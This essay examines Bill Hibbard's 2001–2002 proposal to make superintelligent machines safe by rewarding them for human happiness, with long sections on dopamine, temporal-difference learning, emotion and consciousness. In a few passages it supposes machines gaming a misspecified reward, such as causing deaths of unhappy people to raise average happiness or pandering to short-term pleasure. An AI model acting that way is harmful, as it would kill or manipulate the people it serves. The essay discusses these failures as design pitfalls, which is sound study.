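# Bill Hibbard's reinforcement-learning theory of mind and the case for rewarding machines for human happiness

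## Hibbard's proposal and the ideas it rests on

In *Super-intelligent Machines* (2001), Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, proposed rewarding machines for human happiness so that people could live safely with machines much more intelligent than themselves. Such a machine would learn to repeat actions that made people happy and avoid those that made them unhappy. The proposal came from his theory that people and animals acquire intelligent behaviour by reinforcement, guided by built-in values, and that "emotions" is our name for those values in ourselves. If he was right, whoever sets a machine's built-in values also sets its goals, and the machine learns how to achieve them.

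### Hibbard and his texts

Hibbard made his career in weather graphics. He took a degree in mathematics in 1970 and a master's in computer science in 1974, according to the conference biographies in *William (Bill) L. Hibbard*, from ACM SIGGRAPH, the main professional society for computer graphics. In 1978 he joined Wisconsin's Space Science and Engineering Center as a programmer, and there he became the principal author of Vis5D and VisAD, two free programs that turn weather simulations and other scientific data into moving three-dimensional pictures. He received a PhD in 1995 and retired in July 2004, according to his memoir, *My Career at SSEC* (2006). Artificial intelligence was an old side interest. He had taken a course in it in 1969, and he once wrote, for fun, a program for the board game Othello that nobody at the centre could beat. It searched ahead through possible moves and used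 machine learning to tune its evaluation of positions.

Four texts from 2001 and 2002 set out the theory. The first was a three-page column in *Computer Graphics*, SIGGRAPH's quarterly newsletter. *The Reductionist Apocalypse*, Hibbard's running list of his writings, dates the column to February 2001 and calls it his first publication about intelligent machines, the one that "defines my basic position". He presented it as the summary of a book draft already online. The surviving draft, Hibbard's *Götterdämmerung* (2001), is dated 7 April, so he must have kept revising it after the column appeared. In 2002 he published a four-page conference paper, *Emotions Versus Laws as the Keys to the Ethical Design of Intelligent Machines*. The academic publisher Kluwer released the finished book that October, under the column's title. According to the publisher's notice, which McCarty (2002) circulated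 as *16.269 new Kluwer books*, self-interest drives human learning, but "selfless and compassionate values" must drive machine learning. Hibbard's web page for the book still offers the column as a summary.

In 2006 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI and Hibbard's chief critic, quoted a passage from the column in a draft chapter as an example of a dangerous mistake. Hibbard (2006) objected in a message of 5 June. In a reply headed *Re: Two draft papers*, Yudkowsky explained that he had singled Hibbard out because the passage had appeared in "a peer-reviewed AI journal". He was wrong about that. Hibbard calls the piece a column in its first sentence, and it ran in VisFiles, a slot in the newsletter that he had taken over in 1999 and wrote for about once a year. The sentences Yudkowsky quoted therefore come from a compressed piece for graphics programmers, and probably no referee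 saw them. But Hibbard repeated the scheme almost word for word in the 2002 conference paper, so it is hard to attribute it to haste. He did not post a note headed *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column* until September 2012.

### The proposal

Hibbard's pretext for writing about machine intelligence in a graphics newsletter was a keynote on the subject by the inventor Ray Kurzweil at the SIGGRAPH conference of 2000. Hibbard reports that the talk was so popular the organisers asked Kurzweil back the next day to continue. Kurzweil expected intelligent machines in about 30 years. Hibbard found that overly optimistic and guessed "within about 100 years". He guessed that machines far beyond human intelligence would follow soon after, because intelligent machines would help with the science and engineering of developing them.

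He expected these minds to develop in internet servers and to talk with billions of people at once. He also expected the gap in intelligence between them and people to be larger than any gap between humans. He noted that the highest IQ on record is only about twice the average, while the largest computer of the day might have 10,000 or 100,000 times the power of an average one. People would understand such a mind about as well as pets understand their owners.

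Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, had considered the same prospect in an April 2000 magazine article and called for a ban on intelligent machines, genetic engineering and nanotechnology. Hibbard agreed about the danger but thought a ban was hopeless because voters would not turn down wealth without work. He thought they might accept regulation like that already covering cars and household chemicals. But a regulator can only demand a safety feature that engineers know how to build, so Hibbard needed a design. He dismissed laws of conduct written into the machine, as in Isaac Asimov's robot stories, as inevitably ambiguous.

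In Hibbard's design, engineers first build relatively simple machines that learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. They then hard-wire the result of that learning into more intelligent machines as their innate value, so that these are "positively reinforced when we are happy and negatively reinforced when we are unhappy". The intelligent machines learn their behaviour from this reinforcement.

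Hibbard refined the proposal in the column itself. Besides reacting to the faces in front of it, the machine would learn to predict the future, much as investors' programs try to predict securities prices. Its forecasts of people's happiness, health and wealth would also serve as values. He warned against reducing everything to one number such as average happiness, because a machine could raise the average by causing the deaths of unhappy people. He wanted the machine to act like a mother, who values each of her children and puts her effort where the need is greatest. It would have no values in its own interest because, he reasoned, if we can't understand its thoughts, we will never be able to resolve a conflict between its interests and ours.

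### Learning from reward

The scheme relies on reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns which actions to take from signals of how good or bad the results were. For example, a dog can learn to fetch the newspaper from the garden gate. The dog is the agent, and its actions include sniffing the hedge, picking up the paper and running off. One morning it happens to drop the paper at its owner's feet and gets a biscuit. The taste triggers a signal in the dog's brain, called the reinforcement signal or reward, which strengthens the behaviour that led to it. After enough mornings the dog fetches the paper reliably, though nobody has explained the task to it. In a computer program, the reward is a number, positive for good results and negative for bad ones.

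Biscuits work because dogs have innate values, built-in rules by which food in the mouth produces a positive signal and a burnt paw a negative one. In time, the dog may also grow excited at the sight of the newspaper. This is a derived value, something a learner pursues because it has learned that it leads to what its innate values reward. Hibbard made the same distinction in the 2002 conference paper, writing that students learn new emotions "derived from their innate emotions".

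Rewards arrive at different times, and a learner needs some way to compare a small one now with a larger one later. The standard way is to add up all the future rewards and count the distant ones for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + …

Here r₁ is the reward at the next step, r₂ the reward at the step after that, and so on. The discount factor γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count compared with immediate ones. G is the discounted sum of rewards. The learner looks for the behavior that makes G as large as possible on average, because future rewards are uncertain.

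A dog stands at the gate with a newspaper in its mouth. It can chew the paper now for a reward of 0.5 and get nothing afterwards, or carry it to the house, which brings no reward for three steps and a biscuit worth 1 at the fourth. The return G is 0.5 for chewing and γ³ for carrying, where γ is the discount factor. If γ is 0.9, carrying returns 0.729, so the dog delivers the paper. If γ is 0.7, carrying returns only 0.343, so the dog chews the paper, even though the rewards are the same.

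None of this arithmetic is in the 2001 column. In the 2002 paper Hibbard wrote, without a formula, that machines would balance immediate gratification against the best long-term happiness of humans. Only in a later restatement, *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines* (2005), did Hibbard ask for discount rates that weight long-term life satisfaction heavily, so that machines would not pander to people's immediate pleasure. (A low discount rate is the same thing as a discount factor close to 1.)

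The formula also makes the warning about averages harder to follow, because each r in it is a single number. A machine that serves billions of people therefore needs a rule for weighing one person's happiness against another's before it can learn anything, and the model of a mother's love for her children does not by itself provide one. Hibbard offered such a rule in 2005, when he suggested that machines try to raise the happiness of the least happy people.

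Another difficulty became central to his thinking. Before the biscuit arrived, the dog had sniffed the hedge, barked at the postman, picked up the paper and crossed the lawn. Working out which of those actions deserve credit for the reward is called temporal credit assignment. It gets harder as the delay grows and as the dog does more things during it. The column doesn't mention this problem, but in the 2002 paper Hibbard called it the main difficulty in building a reinforcement learner. He said that animal brains have a known mechanism for solving it when delays are short and predictable, and proposed that consciousness exists to handle the other cases.

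### The signal and the rule behind it

People use the word "reward" both for the signal a learner receives and for the rule that produces the signal. Arguments about Hibbard's proposal quickly go wrong when they confuse the two. The signal is an event at a particular time, such as a burst of activity in a dog's brain or the number +1 arriving in a program. The rule determines which signal every possible situation would produce, including situations the learner has never met, so a dog has its rule before it first tastes a biscuit.

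In Hibbard's machine, the rule is the hard-wired recogniser of happiness, and the signal is the recogniser's output, for example when somebody in the room laughs. Human happiness is a condition of people, separate from both the rule and the signal, and the engineers hope that the recogniser responds to it and nothing else. Two recognisers could give identical signals for every face tested and still give different signals for a face or object that nobody had shown them.

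Hibbard gave an example of how the choice of rule matters even when the aim seems clear. Someone who loves a person usually wants to be with that person. But a rule that rewarded a machine for being in human company would teach it to seek people out whether they liked it or not, and Hibbard recalled Greta Garbo, the film star famous for wanting to be alone. He therefore suggested rewarding the machine when people want to be with it. The two rules might well produce the same rewards on most days, but a machine trained under the second would try to be good company, while one trained under the first might stay with people who wanted it to leave.

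Hibbard did not use separate terms for the signal and the rule. He wrote of "emotional values" in 2001 and 2002 and of "a reinforcement value (reward)" in 2005, and each phrase can mean either one. The context usually shows which he means. When he writes of designing or hard-wiring a machine's values, he means the rule.

### What he meant by "emotion" and "theory of mind"

"Emotion" in these texts is close to a technical term. Learning, Hibbard wrote in the column, needs a set of values that reinforce behaviour positively or negatively, and in humans those values are what we call emotions. His examples of basic values in animals are eating, reproduction, and avoiding pain and danger, which are not what most people would list if asked to name some emotions. What qualifies them is the job they do in learning. Love gets the same treatment. He defined it as wanting us to be happy and prosper,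 so that his demand that machines love all humans comes down to a specification for the reward rule, and an engineer could in principle meet it without settling whether the machine feels anything. (Hibbard did expect such machines to be conscious. He thought people would be responsible for their happiness, and hoped, with the Dalai Lama, that unselfish beings would turn out to be happy ones.)

Hibbard used "theory of mind" to mean a theory of how minds work, whereas psychologists use it for the ability to guess what other people believe and want. In the 2005 essay he described theories of mind as accounts of "mental abilities and motives", and he placed his own in a line with those of Aristotle, who centred his on reason, and Thomas Hobbes, who based his on self-interest. By then he held that a mind consists mainly of many interacting reinforcement learning processes. Each has its own reward,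 inputs, outputs, discount rate and learning algorithm. The algorithm includes a simulation model, which is an internal model of the world that the process uses to trace which behaviours lead to which rewards.

The 2001 theory was far thinner. It claimed that intelligence requires learning and that learning requires values, and for the first claim Hibbard cited no particular study, only "biologists studying the human brain". He argued at more length that machines could have minds at all. Biologists keep finding correlations between mental behaviour and brain function, in patients with brain injuries, in brain scans and in experiments that stimulate parts of the brain with electricity. If physical brains did not explain minds, he wrote, all of these correlations would be coincidences, "which would be absurd", and if minds have physical explanations, people will eventually learn to build them.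 This is a reasonable argument that a mind is something a physical brain does, but it leaves open how the brain does it. The claim about reinforcement needs separate evidence, because the same correlations would appear if brains learned in some way that had little to do with reward.

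## Evidence from brains that emotions act as reinforcement

In the 2002 conference paper, Hibbard added another correlation to his case that minds are physical, this time between mental behaviour and artificial neural networks, which are programs modelled on the way neurons work. His argument still did not address the possibility, described by the psychologist William James in 1898, that the brain transmits a mind from elsewhere, as a lens transmits light. Brain damage would then disturb behaviour even though the brain does not produce the mind. Few neuroscientists take that idea seriously, and an engineer does not need to refute it. The neural networks are a greater difficulty for Hibbard's claim that minds learn by reinforcement. They show how learning might work, but most networks of the time learned from examples labelled with the right answer, without using reward.

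Hibbard took the link between emotion and reinforcement from Francis Crick, the co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, and Gerald Edelman, a Nobel-winning immunologist, both of whom had turned to studying consciousness. On 23 October 2002 he wrote on SL4, a mailing list about superintelligent machines, that both men thought emotions were essential for intelligence because emotions reinforce or select intelligent behaviours. He admitted in the same message that "emotion" is "an overloaded term" and that other neuroscientists use it differently.

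Edelman's theory is the closer match. He held that the brain develops many varied groups of neurons, and that experience strengthens the groups whose activity proves useful. In his theory, what counts as useful is determined by "value systems", small clusters of cells that release chemicals over wide areas of the brain when something important happens. In an interview that NPQ published as *Neural Darwinism*, he said that survival through natural selection "strongly influences the value systems of the brain". This is almost what Hibbard meant by innate values. It is less clear that a value system is an emotion. Metanexus' *Neural Development* combines Edelman's theory with the science of emotion and presents this as a new proposal, in which the brain's emotional centres help to select connections in the cortex.

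Hibbard also cited *Biology of Mind* (1999), a textbook by Deric Bownds, a biologist at his own university, though mainly on the size of human social groups and the minds of apes. The book's chapter on emotion would have been more useful to him. In *Emotional Mind*, Bownds describes patients with frontal lobe damage whom the neurologist Antonio Damasio studied. Their intellect and memory seemed intact, but they could weigh the pros and cons of a doctor's appointment endlessly without choosing a time. In one experiment, players drew cards from several decks and won money or paid fines. Healthy players began to favour the good decks before they could explain why, and their skin response changed as they considered a risky card. The patients had no such response, and they kept choosing badly even after they worked out the right strategy.

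The patients' values seem to have been disconnected from the rest of their minds, which is some of the best evidence for Hibbard's use of the word "emotion". But in 2004 Tiago Maia and James McClelland questioned healthy players more closely and found that those who chose well nearly always knew enough to justify their choices, so hidden feelings may not have been guiding them. The patients also kept much of what people ordinarily call intelligence, which is evidence against the stronger versions of the theory.

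### Dopamine and the prediction error

Neuroscientists studied dopamine to learn what a reinforcement signal in the brain might look like, which the frontal-lobe patients do not show. Neurons release this chemical to influence other neurons, and small clusters of cells in the midbrain send it to regions involved in movement and decisions. Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997), in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, list several older reasons to connect these cells with reward. Cocaine and amphetamine prolong dopamine's effects. Rats will press a bar to stimulate the dopamine pathways through an implanted electrode, often choosing this over food or sex. Animals are slower to learn to press a bar for a food pellet when a drug blocks their dopamine receptors.

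Wolfram Schultz had recorded from single dopamine cells in monkeys. In one task, a monkey learned to touch a lever when a small light came on, and received a drop of fruit juice. At first, most of the cells fired a short burst just after the juice arrived. After several days of training, the monkey reached for the lever as soon as it saw the light, and the cells burst at the light and no longer responded to the juice. If the juice didn't come, their firing dropped well below its usual rate when the juice was due, more than a second after the light. Juice that came half a second early or late set off a burst again.

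A cell that simply registered reward would fire whenever the juice came. These cells fired when events were better than the monkey could have predicted. Peter Dayan and Read Montague, who were theorists, recognised the pattern from temporal-difference learning, a method that Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto had developed in the 1980s. It allows a learner to correct its predictions at every step, without waiting to see how everything turns out. Each moment has a value V, which is the learner's estimate of the discounted sum of rewards from then on. The prediction error, δ (delta), is

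δ(t) = r(t) + γV(t+1) − V(t)

Here r(t) is the reward at time t, V(t) is the value at that time, V(t+1) is the value one step later, and γ is the discount factor. The error is positive if things have turned out better than the learner predicted and negative if they have turned out worse. The learner then corrects its earlier estimate by a fraction of the error. That fraction is the learning rate, α (alpha):

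new V(t) = old V(t) + αδ(t)

Suppose a light comes on, then a tone sounds, and then juice with a reward of 1 arrives. All values start at 0, the learning rate is 0.5, and there is no discounting (γ = 1). On the first trial, the juice produces an error of 1 + 0 − 0 = 1, and the tone's value rises to 0.5. The light's value stays at 0 because the tone's value was still 0 when it sounded. On the second trial, the step from light to tone produces an error of 0.5, and the light's value rises to 0.25. The juice now produces an error of 0.5, which raises the tone's value to 0.75. After the third trial, the light's value is 0.5 and the tone's is 0.875.

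The light comes without warning, so the value just before it stays at 0. When the light appears, it produces an error equal to its current value.

| Trial | Error at the light | Error at the tone | Error at the juice | Light's value afterwards | Tone's value afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.875 |
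| 4 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.125 | 0.6875 | 0.9375 |

The errors on each trial add up to 1, and with practice they move from the juice to the light, as the bursts did in the monkeys. After long training, both values are close to 1. If the juice then fails to arrive, the error is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1, which corresponds to the dip in firing. The learner also solves a small case of temporal credit assignment, because it credits the light for juice that comes two steps later while comparing only neighbouring steps.

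Sutton and Barto modelled their method on animal behaviour, so its fit to that behaviour is not very surprising. Its match with recordings from dopamine cells is much stronger evidence, because they did not use such recordings to design it.

This evidence showed only that the firing of dopamine cells matched an equation. In 2013, Elizabeth Steinberg and colleagues tested whether the bursts cause learning, using an effect called blocking. If a rat already knows that one cue means food and experimenters add a second cue, the rat learns little about the second cue, because the food is no surprise and the error is close to zero. Steinberg and colleagues used genetically modified rats whose dopamine cells fire in response to pulses of light, and set the cells off just as the expected reward arrived. These rats did learn about the second cue, so the artificial error had produced learning that the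 reward alone would not have.

The most important term in the formula for Hibbard's proposal is r(t), the output of the innate rule, and the recordings reveal little about it. Schultz and colleagues simply assume that the brain has access to "a measure of reward value". The dopamine cells responded the same way to juice and to a morsel of apple. A learner with only this signal might learn to approach food when it was thirsty, so the researchers expected other brain structures to track the kind of reward. The cells also did not fire in bursts in response to a puff of air on the hand or salt water in the mouth, which left open how the brain learns from punishment.

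### The model Hibbard cited

In 2002 Hibbard cited a different account of the same cells, a 1999 model of the basal ganglia by Joshua Brown, Daniel Bullock and Stephen Grossberg at Boston University. The basal ganglia are a group of structures deep in the brain that help to select actions. Hibbard called the work "very exciting neuroscience" on SL4.

In the model, two pathways converge on the dopamine cells. *Modeling dopaminergic and other processes involved in learning from reward prediction error* (2014) describes one as an excitatory pathway for reward conditioning and the other as an inhibitory pathway for reward prediction. The cells fire more when excitation is stronger and less when inhibition is stronger. Before training, only the juice excites them, but with practice the light comes to excite them too, through the ventral striatum and several relay stations. The inhibitory pathway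 learns how long after the light the juice arrives. Its cells become active at a range of delays, and a dopamine burst strengthens whichever are active at the time. Once they have learned the delay, their inhibition reaches the dopamine cells when the juice arrives and cancels the burst. If no juice comes, nothing opposes the inhibition and the firing dips.

Brown and his co-authors reproduced the behaviour of dopamine cells before, during and after training, and accounted for recordings from other parts of the circuit, including the ventral striatum. *Neural Dynamics of Autistic Repetitive Behaviors and Fragile X Syndrome* (2018) uses the same circuit and calls the dopamine burst a "Now Print" signal because it reaches many regions at once and promotes learning in all of them. Grossberg (2016) also built on the circuit in a summary of his basal ganglia models.

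The Boston group offered their model as an alternative to temporal-difference learning, but Hibbard cited their paper in a section headed "The Temporal Difference (TD) Solution" in his 2002 conference poster, *Why Are We Conscious?* The two accounts agree about the trained monkey but differ about how training produces its responses. A temporal-difference learner uses one set of values both to produce the burst at the light and to cancel the burst at the juice. In the simplest version, every moment of an empty delay acts like the tone in the example, so the burst should move gradually backwards from juice to light during training. In the Boston model, separate pathways produce one burst and cancel the other, so the first can grow while the second shrinks, without any burst moving through the delay.

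Experiments have had mixed results on whether the dopamine burst moves gradually from the reward back to the cue during learning. Wei-Xing Pan and colleagues did not find this shift in rats in 2005, but Ryunosuke Amo and colleagues reported in 2022 that it occurs in mice, as temporal-difference learning predicts. Pan's group showed that a temporal-difference learner that keeps a fading memory of recent cues can also shift its response to the cue without passing through the times in between, so the absence of a gradual shift does not rule out all temporal-difference methods.

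Hibbard's slip does little to weaken his main claim, because dopamine bursts train behaviour on either account. In the poster, he limited the mechanism to sensorimotor learning and called it "inadequate for learning complex behaviors", which he attributed to consciousness. By his own account, the dopamine evidence applied to the simplest part of what he wanted to explain.

### Pain, juice and money in human brains

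In *Reinforcement Learning as a Context for Integrating AI Research* (2004), Hibbard wrote that "well known reinforcement learning algorithms" had been found in mammal brains, citing the Boston model and a new experiment on pain in people. For that experiment, reported in *Temporal difference models describe higher-order learning in humans* (2004), Seymour, O'Doherty and colleagues scanned volunteers as they learned which cues came before a painful stimulus. An early cue predicted a later one, which predicted the pain, just as the light predicted the tone and the tone predicted the juice. Activity in the ventral striatum and the anterior insula closely followed the errors that a temporal-difference model produced for the same chains of cues.

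The experiment fills part of the gap that Schultz and his co-authors left, since the method fits learning about harm in this case. It is weaker evidence for Hibbard's claim about behaviour, because the volunteers were learning to predict pain, and the experiment did not test whether the same signals taught them what to do about it.

Brain scanners track changes in blood flow and cannot show that dopamine caused them. Montague (2018), in his *Dorcas Cummings Lecture*, makes this point about scans in which people's brain responses moved from a squirt of juice to the cue for it. He also describes measuring dopamine more directly. Surgeons were already placing electrodes in the brains of people with Parkinson's disease and tremor, and Montague's group added a thin carbon fibre that could measure dopamine while the patient bet on a market with a stake of $100. One player lost a fifth of the money.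 The researchers then gave the recording of that player's dopamine to a simple program, which bet everything when dopamine had been rising over the previous five seconds and withdrew when it was falling. The program made 75 per cent. In this single case, the player's brain contained a good signal of value that the player did not act on.

Parkinson's disease offers another test because it destroys dopamine cells. In 2004 Michael Frank and colleagues found that patients who had stopped their medication learned better from bad outcomes than from good ones. Medication that raises dopamine reversed the pattern. This was about the closest that research on people had come to showing that the dopamine signal changes what they learn to choose.

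### Dopamine research since

Later work has complicated the simple picture of 1997. Montague credits Hannah Bayer and Paul Glimcher with the first proper quantitative test, in 2005. In their monkeys, the firing of dopamine cells rose in proportion to the error when a reward was better than predicted, but did not fall in proportion when it was worse.

Dopamine cells also seem to track more than the average reward. Suppose juice worth 1 arrives on half of all trials. A learner that weights good and bad surprises equally will settle on a value of 0.5. If it gives good surprises three times the weight of bad ones, it will settle on 0.75, because three times the good surprise of 0.25 balances the bad surprise of 0.75. A group of learners with different biases can therefore record the whole spread of possible rewards. In *A distributional code for value in dopamine-based reinforcement learning*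 (2020), Will Dabney and colleagues reported such a range of biases among dopamine cells in mice.

Huijeong Jeong and colleagues posed a more radical challenge in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations* (2022). A temporal-difference learner predicts what will follow a cue. Jeong's group proposed that animals instead work out what tends to come before an important event. The two can differ, as when a bell rings before every meal but only half of the rings are followed by a meal. On this account, dopamine marks events whose causes are worth learning. The group measured dopamine in mice that received sugar water at random times and found that the response to each drop grew with experience, whereas a standard prediction error should not grow in this way.

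Lechen Qian and colleagues defended the older view in *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning* (2025). They taught mice that a smell meant a reward, then gave extra rewards at other times. Unannounced extra rewards weakened both the mice's response to the smell and the dopamine signal it triggered, but the effect was much smaller when the extra rewards came with their own cue. Qian's group found that temporal-difference learning could explain this if the model represented the waiting periods properly, and that Jeong's model could not.

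Evidence from mice also casts doubt on the fixed learning rate, α, in the worked example. In a 2023 preprint, Dennis Burke and colleagues reported that mice whose rewards came ten times further apart needed roughly a tenth as many rewards to learn. If α were fixed, the time between trials should not change how much the mice learn from each one.

Most of this is compatible with Hibbard's theory, because an animal is still learning what leads to things it innately values, whether it looks forward or back. One 2025 result even fits his later view of the mind as many reinforcement learners with different discount rates. In *Multi-timescale reinforcement learning in the brain*, Paul Masset and colleagues found that individual dopamine cells in mice discount the future at different rates. *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal* (2025) is harder to reconcile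 with his theory. Francesca Greenstreet and colleagues measured dopamine in the tail, or rear end, of the striatum and found that it tracked how unusual an action was in a given situation, regardless of reward. This signal strengthens whatever the animal keeps doing, so habits can form by repetition.

Research on songbirds suggests how flexible an innate value can be. A young zebra finch memorises an adult male's song and then practises until its own song matches, without any food reward. In 2016 Vikram Gadagkar and colleagues played distorting noise over parts of birds' songs. They found that dopamine cells fired less when the noise spoiled a note, and more when a note that was often spoiled came out clean. The finch first learns to recognise a song and then uses that recognition as its standard of reward. Hibbard proposed the same order for machines, which would first learn to recognise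 human happiness and then be rewarded for it. He did not use the songbird example, but it is a better precedent for his design than experiments that reward monkeys with juice.

### Whether the signal is an emotion

The evidence so far concerns reward, but Hibbard's claim was about emotion. In *Neuronal Reward and Decision Signals*, Schultz (2015) ties learning firmly to prediction errors but notes that emotions are hard to study in animals. Bownds's chapter describes experiments suggesting that the dopamine system draws attention to events that predict reward and does not produce the feeling of pleasure. That would explain why smokers go on smoking after cigarettes have become distasteful. If so, the system that Hibbard relied on can reinforce behavior without making it enjoyable.

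The neuroscientist Edmund Rolls has the theory of emotion most favourable to Hibbard's. In *The Neuroscience of Purpose, Meaning, and Morals*, Rolls (2018) defines emotions as states produced by rewards and punishers. A rapidly approaching bus produces fear, for example, and the end of something unpleasant produces relief. Genes specify which things are rewarding without any learning, so they set the animal's goals but leave it free to find any action that reaches them. This is very close to Hibbard's account of innate values, except that Rolls treats an emotion as the result of meeting a reward or punisher, whereas Hibbard treats it as the standard that makes something a reward.

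Rolls also thinks that people have a separate reasoning system, which can plan over many steps and work for other goals. Someone may decide to have no children and devote their life to opera, against the interests of their genes. Hibbard could answer that the opera lover is still pursuing reward, but less directly and with derived values. Rolls writes of "rationally planned rewards", so the disagreement may be smaller than it looks. But if reasoning can set new goals, choosing a mind's innate values does not determine all of its goals.

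After decades studying how rats learn about threats, Joseph LeDoux argued in *Rethinking the Emotional Brain* (2012) that researchers should call the circuits that detect danger and trigger defences "survival circuits", and should not treat them as the source of conscious fear. A person's body can react to a threat the person never consciously saw. In his view, feeling fear requires further processing in which the brain represents what is happening to it.

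Lisa Feldman Barrett goes further, arguing in *How Emotions Are Made* (2017) that the brain constructs each emotion from bodily sensations and learned concepts, so that anger has no single circuit or fixed bodily pattern. She accepts that people have a basic sense of feeling good or bad, and Hibbard's reinforcement could perhaps rest on that. Her account is more damaging to his engineering, because she holds that people often feel an emotion without making the matching face, and make the face without feeling the emotion. If she is right, a machine that learned its values from smiles and frowns would have poor evidence to learn from. Hibbard, however, wrote in 2002 that recognising happiness "should not be difficult" for relatively simple machines.

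LeDoux and Barrett do not refute Hibbard, because he defined "emotion" by its role in learning, but they make it harder to cite research on human feeling as support for his theory. There is good evidence for the innate values and teaching signal he describes, but much less for his claim that these are what people call emotions.

### Learning by reward and being intelligent

James Rogers, another member of SL4, objected in October 2002 that a system must already be intelligent before it can learn anything. Hibbard replied that he had never said intelligence was learned, only that "intelligent behaviors are learned". The reply is fair, but even this narrower claim is broad, and finding reinforcement learning in a brain does not show that the brain acquires all its intelligent behaviour that way.

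Psychologists had known since 1930 that animals can learn without a reward. Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik let rats wander through a maze for ten days with no food at the end. When food appeared on the eleventh day, the rats almost immediately ran the maze as well as others that had found food there all along. They had already learned the layout, and the food gave them a reason to use it. In 1999, the computational neuroscientist Kenji Doya proposed that the basal ganglia handle reinforcement learning, the cerebellum learns from errors with a known correct answer, and the cortex learns from patterns in the input. This division is too neat, but any version of it links dopamine to only one of several kinds of learning.

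By 2004 Hibbard had moved partly in this direction. He wrote that the brain also memorises, quickly and by a different mechanism, and that a design for an artificial brain should include processes for remembering. He also accepted that evolution had given human brains useful assumptions about the world before they learned anything. But he still counted learning a world model as reinforcement, with accurate prediction as the reward. Tolman's rats would then fit the theory, because they were earning a reward for prediction as they explored.

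Defending Hibbard's theory by counting learning from predictions as reinforcement makes the term too broad. When an animal predicts what it will see round a corner and then looks, it sees the whole correct answer and can correct each part of its prediction. When it gets a drop of juice, it learns only a single quantity and must work out which of its actions led to the reward. If both count as reinforcement, then so does nearly all learning, including that of language models, which get most of their knowledge by predicting text. The dopamine recordings would then no longer favour Hibbard's theory over its rivals.

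Hibbard's safety proposal doesn't need the broad claim. A machine could learn about the world in any way, as long as reward governs what it chooses to do. The rats in the maze therefore don't challenge the proposal, but it is challenged by the habits in Greenstreet's research that form without reward and by the goals that Rolls's reasoning system may set for itself.

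## The theory that consciousness simulates delayed consequences

In 2002 Hibbard proposed that consciousness connects actions with rewards that come much later. The monkeys in Schultz's experiments waited a second or two for their juice, but someone who sows tomato seeds in April waits until August for the first tomato and does thousands of other things in the meantime. A burst of dopamine at the first bite comes far too late to strengthen the sowing directly. If people learn such behaviour by reinforcement, something else must connect the action with its reward.

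The theory appears in the poster Hibbard prepared for a consciousness conference in Tucson, Arizona, in 2002, and in that year's conference paper. It is not in his 2001 column. There he wrote that machines could learn to predict people's future happiness, but he connected consciousness with social life. He thought that early humans differed from other animals because they could keep up relationships with 150 to 200 others, and that a machine's level of consciousness would depend on how many people it could know.

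### From real delays to imagined ones

The mechanism that Hibbard took from dopamine research can handle a sequence of actions. Hibbard explained in the poster that the learner treats the predicted reward for one action as the reward for the action before it. But a brain also has to track the time between events. In the Boston model, it does so with cells that become active at various delays after a cue. If juice follows the light by two seconds on one trial and twenty on the next, those cells cannot cancel the burst at the right moment. Nobody has proposed cells that could time a delay of four months.

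Hibbard argued that imagination solves this problem because imagined events can follow one another much faster than real ones. A gardener can picture sowing, watering, picking and eating in ten seconds, with nothing irrelevant in between. The delays between these pictures are short and predictable, so the mechanism that links a light to juice can also link the imagined sowing to the imagined tomato, and strengthen the gardener's inclination to sow. Someone thinking about a chess game or a problem in life, Hibbard wrote in the 2002 paper, is "learning behaviors for the real events from those simulations". A person can also imagine the same situation many times without living through it. The poster partly credits the neuroscientist Roland Suri, who had suggested that the brain's internal model represents events on a compressed time scale.

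Hibbard thought the simulator was at work in ordinary perception as well as in daydreams. In perception it fills in details that the senses miss, which causes some illusions and false memories. When someone dreams, remembers or imagines, it runs independently of the senses. He also pointed out that new skills take conscious attention but often stop needing it with practice. A learner driver thinks about every gear change, while an experienced driver can hold a conversation at the same time. One would expect this if consciousness helped with learning.

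The poster's final argument for the theory is based on natural selection. Complex animals must solve the credit assignment problem, and the dopamine mechanism solves only part of it. Consciousness is a simulator that solves the rest, so conscious animals have an advantage in survival and reproduction. But the claim that consciousness is such a simulator is the theory the argument is supposed to support. The rest of the argument explains well why brains that simulate would evolve, but not why the simulation would feel like anything.

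The account of learning also has a gap. The gardener's mental film is useful only if it is accurate, and a person who has never seen a tomato plant might imagine the fruit appearing overnight. To run the right film, the brain must already know that sowing leads to tomatoes, which is the connection it was supposed to discover. The simulator can still break the problem into shorter steps, such as seed to sprout, sprout to flower and flower to fruit, and the gardener can check each prediction separately. But errors add up. If each step is right 95 per cent of the time, a chain of twenty steps is right only about 36 per cent of the time (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36).

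### Four stages of brain evolution

In a message to Yudkowsky on 13 December 2002, Hibbard set out the order in which he thought brains had evolved, based partly on Bownds's textbook:

1. Nerve cells connect sensors to actions, so that the animal simply reacts.
2. Animals learn their responses, and the first values appear, such as "eating is good".
3. Brains begin to simulate, processing experiences that are not happening at the time, and so begin to solve the temporal credit assignment problem.
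4. Simulation becomes more sophisticated, with planning and models of other animals' minds, and social values develop that support teamwork.

Hibbard repeated most of this sequence in his 2004 talk *The Right Question About Machine Consciousness*. On a slide headed *Brain evolution*, he called simulation "the root of consciousness".

The third stage is the one to test, because animals can learn over long delays in at least one other way. A rat that falls ill hours after drinking something with a new flavour will avoid that flavour. According to the review *Taste Processing*, vertebrates and some invertebrates learn this way, so the ability does not seem to need a very complex brain.

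Two recent studies of mice suggest how the brain links a flavour to an illness that comes later. Zimmerman, Bolkan and colleagues (2025), in *A neural mechanism for learning from delayed postingestive feedback*, found that the illness reactivates the brain's representation of the flavour, even though the mouse tasted it minutes or hours earlier. This is a little like Hibbard's simulation, since the brain processes a flavour that is no longer in the mouth. Fleming, Pauli and colleagues (2026), in *A cholinergic eligibility trace facilitates amygdala plasticity in flavour avoidance learning*, describe a slower chemical process that involves no simulation. Certain cells release acetylcholine, a signalling chemical, both when a mouse drinks something new and when it later feels sick. The acetylcholine makes cells in the amygdala more responsive for long enough to help connect the two events.

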